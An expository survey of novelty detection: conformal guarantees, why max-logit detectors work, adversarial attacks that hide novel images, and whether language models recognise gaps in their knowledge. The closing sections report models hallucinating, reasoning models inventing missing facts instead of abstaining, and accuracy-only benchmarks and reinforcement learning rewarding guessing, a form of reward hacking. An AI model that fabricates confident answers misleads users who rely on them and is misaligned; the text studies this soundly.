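A guarantee about false alarms avoids these difficulties because it concerns only known items. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied a way to get one from any anomaly detector. The user sets aside n known items that the detector did not train on, called the calibration set, and compares each new input x with them:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration items with a score at least as high as x's) / (n + 1)

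If 19 of 999 calibration insects score at least as high as a new insect, the new insect's p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A new insect from a known class is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration insects, so it has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less. Flagging inputs with p-values that low therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, for any sample size and any detector.

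The test does not guarantee any detection rate. If the "anomaly score" were a random number, the test would still have a false alarm rate of at most 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of novel items. The 5% limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so a user with an unlucky set may get more false alarms for as long as the system runs. Bates and colleagues gave a stricter version that keeps the false alarm rate within the limit for any chosen share of users, such as 95%, though it detects somewhat fewer novel items.

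They also bounded the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. With m inputs and a limit of 10%, the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the limit holds even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

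The limit is attractive when novel items are rare, but the procedure may meet it by flagging nothing. With 999 calibration insects, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. In a batch of 18,279 specimens, the procedure could flag specimens with that p-value only if there were at least 183 of them. In the Finnish survey, even a perfect detector would have given that p-value to only about 90 specimens, the 72 novel ones and about 18 known ones, so the procedure would usually have flagged none. A calibration set of 10,000 would solve this.

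Recent work in this area still mostly concerns false alarms. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of alarms that are false, rather than the average share. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) aims to detect more novelties. Its p-values are valid at every sample size, but its efficiency result holds only in the limit of large samples.

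### Learning from classes seen once

In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead treat known and new classes as parts of one large population, so a new class is one that has not turned up yet. The data must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Under this assumption, classes seen exactly once provide evidence about classes not seen at all. The next specimen belongs to a new class if no other specimen in the sample shares its label. Once it is added, every specimen in the sample is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a new class is the expected share of specimens that are the only one of their class. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used this idea to estimate the probability of finding a new species. If 29 species occur once among 999 specimens, the version by Xie and colleagues gives (29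 + 1)/1,000, or 3%.

Their classifier outputs a set of possible labels, which may include a "joker" that stands for any new class. At a 90% setting, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, where the joker counts as right for a new class. Ordinary conformal classifiers can fall far short of this because they have no joker. In one example with many rare classes, their sets could contain the right label at most 50% of the time.

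However, the method limits the share of all specimens that are new and have no joker in their set, which doesn't guarantee a detection rate. If that limit is 5% and new species make up only 3% of specimens, the classifier can meet it without ever including the joker. A limit of 0.3% would ensure that at least 90% of new specimens got a joker on average, but the joker would then also appear in the sets of many known specimens.

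### When the known classes drift

Even false alarm guarantees fail if the known classes change after calibration. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% false alarm rate produced 19.4% on average. He proposes recalibrating the threshold on the unlabelled stream, which may contain novel items. Where drift was substantial, this cut the average false alarm rate to 4.2%, but it typically kept only about two-thirds of the detections that a threshold set with labels would have made.

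Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 specimens are known and 50 are novel, and that all 50 novel ones score in the range of the top tenth of known ones. That range contains 95 known specimens and 50 novel ones, 145 in total. Without labels, nobody can rule out that all 1,000 are known and that their scores have drifted upwards. In that case, a 10% limit on false alarms allows only 100 alarms. If the novel specimens' scores are distributed like those of the known specimens in that range, any threshold that stays within the limit catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the novel specimens.

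Balachandran also studied detectors that update themselves by storing the inputs that look most novel as examples of novelty. Some of these inputs are actually known items, stored by mistake. In his measurements, when a share ρ of the stored examples were mistakes, the chance that the next one would be a mistake was about 0.05 + 0.945ρ. Mistakes therefore build up, as Bendale and Boult had warned, until they make up more than 90% of the stored examples. Judging new examples only against a fixed set of known items prevented this and kept the share of mistakes below about 11% in the main tests.

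### Contradiction or change of assumptions

No guarantee can cover every possible novelty. Guarantees that limit misses add an assumption about the novel items, such as a sample that represents them or a minimum distance from everything known. This assumption makes novel items as a group a known unknown, much as a "leak" probability does for the unlisted causes of a car failing to start, although each new class is still an unknown unknown.

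That change is more useful when surprises recur. Nets bring up twigs and unlisted insects every year, so we can learn a good deal about the next catch from a large enough sample of this one, and an expert can label some of it to check. A disease or vehicle that does not exist yet cannot be sampled, so a claimed detection rate would rest entirely on an untested guess about how different the new thing will look.

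## Why deep networks notice missing familiar features

A method with a guaranteed detection rate can still raise many false alarms if its anomaly score separates known and novel items badly. One of the best scores for deep networks is also one of the simplest, and researchers were using it before they could explain why it works.

### Outliers in measurements and in images

In a table of measurements, a new class often shows up as an outlier. A famous dataset lists the petal and sepal sizes of three species of iris. If a classifier knows only *versicolor* and *virginica*, a *setosa* flower stands out because its petals are much shorter. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, puts a number on this:

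Dₖ² = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Here z is the list of measurements and μₖ is the average list for class k. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies within a class and how the measurements vary together. With a single measurement, Dₖ is the number of standard deviations between z and the average. If known petals average 4.3 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, a petal of 1.5 cm is 5.6 standard deviations away. The anomaly score is the smallest Dₖ² over all the known classes.

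The same formula applies to a neural network if z is the list of feature values from which the last layer computes the logits. But on these learned features it often works badly. A simpler score takes the largest logit and treats a low value as a sign of novelty:

A(x) = −maxₖ ℓₖ

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, showed how strong this "max logit" score can be on Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones. The usual baseline, the largest softmax probability, had a published AUROC of 0.577. Longer training, more varied training images and other standard improvements raised it to 0.827, and switching to max logit then gave 0.830. The best specialised method reached 0.825 with the same improvements. All three improved methods did much better than Brignac and Mahalanobis's two-network system did on a split of the same size.

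Most of the gain therefore came from training a better classifier. Across several small benchmarks, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting novel ones. Using logits instead of softmax probabilities helps a little more, because softmax discards the logits' overall level, which tends to be lower for novel images.

In the talk *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) said that this approach "should not work". A classifier only has to tell the known classes apart, so its training should discard everything else about an image, including whatever makes a new object look new. He reported an experiment by his student Risheek Garrepalli that measured how much of this information survives. Garrepalli trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs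 of animals and vehicles. Max logit separated these six classes from the other four with an AUROC of 0.776. A separate program given the network's features and labelled examples of the four novel classes reached 0.905. When the network itself had trained on all ten classes, the figure was 0.987.

The features thus contain a good deal of information about novelty that max logit does not use. But extracting it required labelled examples of the novel classes, which a deployed system would not have. Dietterich admitted he had no theory of why better classifiers were also better at detecting novelty.

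### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed an explanation they called the familiarity hypothesis. Under it, max logit works mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, not that novel ones are present.

Suppose an insect classifier has features that respond to tail filaments, gills and wing pads, and each has a weight of 1 in the mayfly logit. A listed mayfly activates all three at 3, so its logit is 9. A twig might activate the tail feature at 2 and the others not at all, which gives a logit of 2. If its logits for the other classes are also low, max logit flags it. The twig's bark doesn't affect this result, because telling insects apart never required a feature for bark. An unlisted mayfly with slightly unusual wing pads might have activations of 3, 3 and 2, which give a logit of 8, so it would probably pass as a listed one.

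Earlier studies had found that novel images tend to produce smaller activations, usually measured by the norm of the feature list, ‖z‖ = √(Σⱼ zⱼ²). In plots of the feature space, training has pulled the known classes outwards into separate clusters, while novel images mostly lie near the centre. Dietterich and Guyer counted the features with activations above 1 in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes activated about ten features on average, and images from the other four classes activated about six.

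This pattern is common but not universal. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) also found smaller norms for novel images, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of birds. But in *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out that PostMax, a recent method, relies on novel images having larger norms, as they do in some big modern networks. They found no consistent pattern across networks, or even across the classes of one network. A small norm is therefore only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, which concerns the features that matter for a particular class.

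Wang and colleagues also measured the strongest activation at four depths of a network. For images from novel CIFAR-10 classes, this activation was almost the same as for known images in the early layers, which mostly respond to edges and textures, and differed only in the later layers. Photographs of house numbers produced unusual activations in the early layers, but some of this difference had disappeared by the later ones. A network can therefore lose some of the evidence that an image is unusual before it computes the logits.

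### The blurring experiment

A novel object might also lower a logit by activating features that count against the class, as when a cat's fur lowers the logit for "aeroplane". The network would then be detecting the presence of something new. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with photographs from the PASCAL collection, in which people have outlined every object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including aeroplanes, dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses, as novel classes.

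To find out which features respond to the object and which to the background, they replaced the object in each known image with a heavily blurred copy. If a feature's average activation for a class fell, they called it a presence feature, and if it rose, an absence feature. They then divided each group by the sign of the feature's weight in the class's logit, which gave four types. A positive presence feature for "dog" might respond to a snout, while a negative absence feature activates when something dogs have is missing and lowers the logit.

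The contribution of feature j to the logit of class k is its weight multiplied by its activation, wⱼₖzⱼ. Dietterich and Guyer compared each contribution in a novel image with its average over known images of the class that the network had chosen:

drop = average of wⱼₖzⱼ over known images − wⱼₖzⱼ in the novel image

For the novel image with the lowest max logit, the drops added up as follows:

| | Presence features | Absence features |
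|---|---|---|
| Positive weight | 6.232 | 0.050 |
| Negative weight | 0.130 | 1.114 |

Positive presence features account for 83% of the total drop, while features whose presence counts against the class account for less than 2%, so the alternative explanation fails for this image. This image was the most extreme of 857 novel images, but positive presence features also explained nearly all the variation in max logit across the rest. The images that were hardest to detect activated these features more than an average image of the known class did.

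The method would miss features that respond only to an object's outline, because blurring leaves the outline intact and these features would count as neutral. The classifier was also a rather weak detector, with an AUROC of 0.671 on these images, so the result is about how max logit works, not how well it can perform.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that max logit would be better than the Mahalanobis distance at detecting novel classes, because each logit gives most weight to the features that matter for its own class. The Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes, so it weights a feature the same way for a dog as for a train. On CIFAR-10, with six known and four novel classes, max logit had an AUROC of 0.883 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.597. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the figures were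 0.814 and 0.454, so the Mahalanobis distance did worse than random guessing.

Their second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would cause false alarms. When they compared blurred images of known objects with ordinary images of novel ones, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to chance. Blurring the whole object is an extreme form of occlusion, but partial occlusion has an effect in the same direction. In a stream survey, a leaf covering half of a listed stonefly lowers the stonefly's logit, so the system may flag the insect as novel.

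The remaining prediction was that training on extra classes would help, even if the system never has to name them. Dietterich and Guyer took 10 known and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny photographs. A network trained on the 10 known classes had an AUROC of 0.757. Training on another 80 classes as well, while still computing the score from only the 10 known logits, raised the AUROC to 0.886.

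The extra classes made the features more specialised. With 10 classes, most features were active on 30% to 50% of the known images, while with 90 classes, many more features were active on only a few images. A feature that responds to anything with four legs can separate dogs from trucks, but it also responds to unlisted four-legged animals. To separate dogs from wolves and foxes too, the network needs more specific features, which an unlisted animal is less likely to activate.

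Even then, novel images activated fewer features than known ones, and the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.588. Dietterich and Guyer saw a parallel in a 1970 experiment with kittens that had seen only vertical or only horizontal lines in their early months. When someone shook a rod in front of two of these cats, the one raised with vertical lines played with it only when it was vertical, and the other only when it was horizontal. Networks may similarly detect only the kinds of variation that their training contained.

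### Outlier exposure

Auxiliary training needs labels for the extra classes. Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, works with unlabelled images of other things. The network learns to classify known images as usual, and a second term in the training loss pushes it to give equal probabilities to all K classes for every outlier image x′:

loss = −log p(y | x) − (λ/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)

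For the outlier, the sum makes the loss smallest when each class has probability 1/K. The constant λ sets the weight given to outliers.

Wang and colleagues found that this works extremely well on small benchmarks. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC of max logit on six outside datasets from 0.944 to 0.986. On larger and harder tests, it often made detection worse. For a classifier of bird species, using photographs of places as outliers lowered the AUROC on the easier novel species from 0.883 to 0.792, and a broad collection of web photographs lowered it to 0.752. With ImageNet as the known data, photographs of places slightly raised the AUROC on an easy set of novel classes, from 0.803 to 0.824.

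They attribute the success on small benchmarks largely to the training outliers, which happened to resemble the test outliers in feature space. The network had in effect practised on similar images. It is hard to find a collection of outliers that covers everything a large classifier might encounter. For a stream survey, photographs of leaves and twigs would be sensible outliers, but they would teach the network little about a mayfly species outside its known classes.

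### Novel objects with familiar features

If max logit measures missing familiar features, it should fail to detect a novel object that has all of them, such as an elephant with wings. Suppose the elephant logit gives a weight of 1 to features for a trunk and large ears, and 0 to a feature for wings that the network learned from birds. An ordinary elephant with activations of 3, 3 and 0 and a winged elephant with activations of 3, 3 and 3 both have a logit of 6, so the wings don't change the score.

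A novel object beside a familiar one causes the same problem. If a photograph shows a stonefly of a known kind next to an unknown larva, the stonefly activates its usual features and the max logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer suggested locating each object first and scoring it separately, which helps if the detector also finds objects of unknown kinds.

They also predicted that an attacker could easily raise a logit and so disguise a novel image as a known one. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on Tiny-ImageNet with 20 known classes. The simplest attack calculates how the max logit responds to each pixel and then changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it:

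x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ maxₖ ℓₖ(x))

As predicted, the attack raised the logits, pushing the median max logit above the 99th percentile of the original test images. But when Enevoldsen and colleagues applied it to every image, the AUROC barely fell, because the known images' logits rose too and the ranking stayed much the same. Attacks that lowered the logits changed the scores less but destroyed the ranking, because the logits of known images fell more than those of novel ones.

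The results were very different when the attacker knew which images were novel. Raising the logits of only the novel images cut the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.12 with a single step and to 0.01 with repeated small steps. Lowering the logits of only the known images cut it to 0.34 with a single step and to 0.06 with repeated steps. An attacker who wants to hide a particular object would know that it is novel, so these figures are more relevant to security. The experiments used one small network and assumed the attacker had full access to it.

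### Closely related species

Novel objects with familiar features turn up in insect surveys even without an attacker, because unlisted species often resemble listed ones. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting confident errors the "familiarity trap".

Lang and colleagues measured the effect with iNat2021, which contains 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained one network on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, both from scratch, so that no earlier training could have included the novel species. They then grouped the novel species by their distance from the nearest known one in the biological classification. A novel species at distance 1 shares a genus with a known one, a species at distance 2 shares only a family, and so on up to distance 7, where the novel images show plants and fungi.

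At distance 1, max logit had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. A random unlisted insect from a known genus therefore looked less novel than a random listed one about a quarter of the time. Detection generally improved with distance, but it got worse between distance 6, which contains other animals, and distance 7, which includes plants. Lang and colleagues suggest that this happens because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs. The features for leaves and branches would then be familiar, even though plants are biologically as far from birds as anything in the collection. The familiarity hypothesis would predict this, but they did not test their explanation directly.

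Max logit did best up to distance 6. For plants and fungi, the disagreement among five networks trained from different starting points did better. The distance to the nearest training image was the worst of the three scores at both extremes.

Finer labels improved detection, in line with the prediction about auxiliary classes. A network trained to name bird species detected novel birds better than one trained to name only genera, families or orders, even when the novel birds belonged to a different family or order from all the known ones. Lang and colleagues also penalised features that indicate an insect's or bird's broader group, so that close relatives would have less in common. This raised the AUROC at distance 1 from 0.680 to 0.699 for birds and from 0.753 to 0.766 for insects, but it made distant species harder to detect.

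Vaze and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using labelled traits such as bill shape and breast colour. On birds, max logit had an AUROC of 0.883 for novel species that shared few traits with the known ones and 0.793 for those that shared more. On ImageNet, switching to novel classes more similar to the known ones lowered performance by about 6 percentage points, while increasing the number of novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. This confirms that openness, which depends only on the number of classes, is a poor measure of difficulty.

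The ImageNet figures call for some caution because, according to work cited by Rabinowitz and colleagues, the novel sets used in these tests overlap with the known ImageNet classes by more than 40%. A detector therefore loses points for correctly treating a mislabelled image as familiar. The same problem affects Dietterich and Guyer's ImageNet results, but not their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results.

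### Scores that respond to unexpected features

The network has a wing feature, but that feature has little effect on the elephant logit, so the network classifies the winged elephant as a familiar elephant. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness, which they call attenuation. Training a network to separate the known classes gives most features a weight near zero in any one class's logit. An unknown object can therefore activate those features strongly without changing the logit much.

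One remedy is to compare the whole pattern of activations with the class's average pattern. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common:

cos(z, μ) = Σⱼ zⱼμⱼ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

If the average elephant has activations of 3, 3 and 0, an ordinary elephant has a similarity of 1. For the winged elephant, with 3, 3 and 3, the similarity is 18 / (4.24 × 5.20), or about 0.82. The wings lower the similarity, even though the two animals had identical logits.

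COSTARR joins the list of an image's features to a list of the same features multiplied by the class's weights. It then computes the joined list's similarity to the class average and multiplies that similarity by the rescaled max logit. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and only slightly lower, 8.14, for the most confidently misclassified novel images. The average COSTARR scores were 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the novel ones.

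Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five networks with several sets of novel images. Their main curve plots the share of known images that the system accepts and names correctly against the share of novel images that it wrongly accepts. On Hiera-H, a large modern network, the area under this curve was 0.706 for max logit and 0.812 for COSTARR, using novel images that other researchers had checked for overlap with ImageNet. Similarity computed from the raw features alone reached 0.809, and from the weighted features alone 0.807. Most of the gain on that network seems to come from comparing patterns of features instead of summing them into one number, and little from combining the raw and weighted features.

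These results support the familiarity hypothesis as an explanation of max logit, but they undermine the idea that max logit will generally outperform distance measures. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that idea. It showed that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance depends strongly on the norm of the feature list and misses novel images with small norms. Dividing each list by its norm before computing the distance largely removes the problem. Part of the distance's poor performance in Dietterich and Guyer's tests may therefore come from this dependence rather than from ignoring which features matter for which class.

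By 2026 neither approach was clearly ahead. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compared them on six sets of novel images and found an average AUROC of 0.803 for max logit and 0.805 for Mahalanobis++. Max logit did better on images from CIFAR-10 (0.800 to 0.752), while Mahalanobis++ did better on textures such as fabric or bark (0.852 to 0.793), so the choice again depends on which kinds of novel images the designers expect. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead measure how much a new image would add to the diversity of the training features. They report state-of-the-art results on several image benchmarks.

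All of these scores can respond to a learned feature in an unexpected place, such as wings on an elephant, but not to something that activates no learned feature. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to close that gap by checking how much of the image the network had used. They built their detector from a network whose computation, for any given image, reduces to a single set of weights on the input. These weights show which parts of the image produced the output. The novelty score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the weights and the image, so it is high when much of the image remains unexplained. They add this to an ordinary familiarity score, the distance to the two nearest training images in feature space.

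The combination reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. On photographs of manufactured goods with small defects, where nearly everything in the image is familiar, its AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.879 for the best earlier general method. A specialised method that compares small patches of the image with stored patches from normal products scored 0.991 on these photographs, but only 0.672 on CIFAR-10, where whole objects are novel.

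Dietterich and Guyer proposed training a detector for anything in a photograph that looks interesting. If it picked out a region where few learned features were active, the region might contain a novel object. In a talk at Oregon State University's *AI Seminar*, Dietterich suggested the more ambitious goal of having networks describe objects by separate attributes, as the iris table does. Petal length means the same thing for *setosa* as for the two known species, so a new value is easy to recognise as new. A network that has learned only to tell two species apart may have no feature that measures petal length in this way.

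## Whether language models recognise what they do not know

A large language model has features for most things people write about, including petal length. It can also write any name, so it has no fixed list of classes that a new object could fall outside. In terms of Dietterich's nested sets, such a model can represent nearly everything that people know. He expects a Onewheel to be novel even to a foundation model, but thinks the model should have the right features to describe it and distinguish it from familiar objects.

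He also warned that the model's knowledge may be unreliable. A model that can represent a statement doesn't necessarily know whether it is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

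For a language model, the novel input is therefore a question it has no basis for answering, though the wording can be ordinary. The question may be about a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday, something that does not exist, such as an invented athlete, or an event that happened after training. If the model answers "I don't know", it has represented the gap, and the missing answer is a known unknown. If it makes up an answer, the gap stays hidden and the user gets a confident error. Unlike MYCIN, a language model has no list to check, because its facts are spread across its weights.

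### Errors from facts seen once

The first stage of training, called pretraining, fits the model's probabilities to a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues proved that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof uses the model as a judge. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. On a test set with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, the judge gets some share m wrong. The model's own rate of producing errors is then at least:

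error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, which pretraining encourages. For a birthday that never appeared in the text, the judge can do no better than chance, so m is 1/2. With one right date and 364 wrong ones, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364 − δ, or about 99.7% minus δ. A random guess among 365 dates is also wrong about 99.7% of the time.

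The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many gaps there are in a model's knowledge, much as the number of species seen once in a survey indicates how many remain unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

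This does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, although it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. Later training can make a language model behave more like this program, provided something inside the model distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't.

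### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in three small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama family. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here x is the list of the network's activations at the end of a name, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

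The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, and some worked for all four kinds of name. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another on "Turquoise Submarine", which the Beatles never recorded. The researchers also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often, though some of the titles may have occurred in earlier text.

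To test whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues turned them up by adding a multiple of dⱼ to x in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, using 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the model declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. All these features came from the model before chat training, so the training to decline probably used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

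Interpretability work in 2025 traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, but features for known people and topics suppress it. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays because his name activates these known-entity features. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines to answer. When researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

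The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-entity features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked the same question about a less famous researcher, the model declined without intervention.

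This may help explain a puzzle in the statistical theory. Made-up references are a notorious kind of hallucination, yet most publications appear in many places online, so few of them should be facts seen only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles poorly. If so, familiar authors' names could make the problem worse by switching off the refusal. But the Karpathy case is a single example, and the mechanism was only partly traced. The interventions needed much stronger activations than normal, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

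### Comparison with the familiarity hypothesis

Haiku's default refusal works much as the familiarity hypothesis describes for image classifiers, where a low max logit reflects the absence of familiar features. The model declines unless something familiar prevents it, so it does not need a feature for Michael Batkin. A question about Karpathy can pass as familiar, like the winged elephant, because his name suppresses the refusal even if the model cannot recall his papers.

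The similarity is weaker inside the network. In Dietterich and Guyer's blurring experiment, features that count against a class contributed almost nothing to the low score, but the Gemma models have features that become active on unknown names and cause refusals. These features may still work by detecting the absence of something familiar. In Haiku, the unknown-name features seem to be active for any name until the model recognises it.

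The two kinds of network are also trained differently. The classifier is not trained to reject anything, so an engineer has to read its max logit and compare it with a threshold. Chat models are trained on examples of declining to answer, so the signal can change their answer without an outside threshold.

The most important difference is that the elephant's wings are visible in the photograph, so a better score could detect them, whereas every word in the question about Karpathy is familiar and only the answer is missing. A measure of how unusual the question looks cannot reliably catch this case, because the model may be able to answer similar questions about the same person correctly. The model needs an estimate of whether it can recall this particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known once the model got two facts about it right, which does not provide that estimate.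 However, they also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and help to predict wrong answers.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

A model may recognise every name in a question and still lack the information to answer it. Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give. The drug and the arithmetic are familiar, but the question leaves out the dog's weight. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or concern events after the model was trained. Others are subjective, omit a necessary fact or leave the user's intention unclear.

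The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained, and expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average.

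Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which had learned to write out long chains of steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics, where reasoning training normally helps. The researchers had made some of the mathematics tests by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

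Raising the reasoning limit for one of them from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) improved its accuracy on answerable problems. Its abstention stayed about the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Its written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to use it to abstain.

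The Tülu 3 family of models, with versions published from each stage of training, provides some evidence about the cause. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made abstention worse. Instructions on when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are better evidence about the effect of this kind of training than about the performance of current models.

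### Why guessing pays

A reward for correct answers alone makes guessing worthwhile. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*, apply this point to the tests that developers use to compare and select models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

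p − L(1 − p)

Ordinary accuracy scoring sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. With a penalty, guessing scores better only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

For example, suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and know the same 60 answers. One declines the other 40. The other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time, and so gets 8 more right and 32 wrong:

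| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 | −28 |

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would pick o4-mini. But o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

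They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, in standard benchmarks as well as in special tests for hallucination. To see what difference this would make, they tried a simple safeguard on four models from 2025, in which the model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this reduced GPT-5's share of right answers from 49% to 42% and its share of wrong ones from 44% to 14%. The safeguard therefore lowers GPT-5's score if only accuracy is measured. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too.

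In the same experiment, the models judged their own knowledge poorly. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

### Capability and incentive

Those negative scores also complicate the argument about incentives, because the models were told the penalty and still answered too often. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or habits from earlier training may have outweighed the instruction. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest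 responses differ.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the incentive argument from leaderboards to training. Some developers use GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, for reinforcement learning as well as for testing. The reward is zero unless the response contains the right number, so declining to answer gets the same reward as a wrong guess. A model can learn to always produce a number, and this habit can carry over to problems that have no solution. This fits the drop in abstention in the last stage of Tülu's training.

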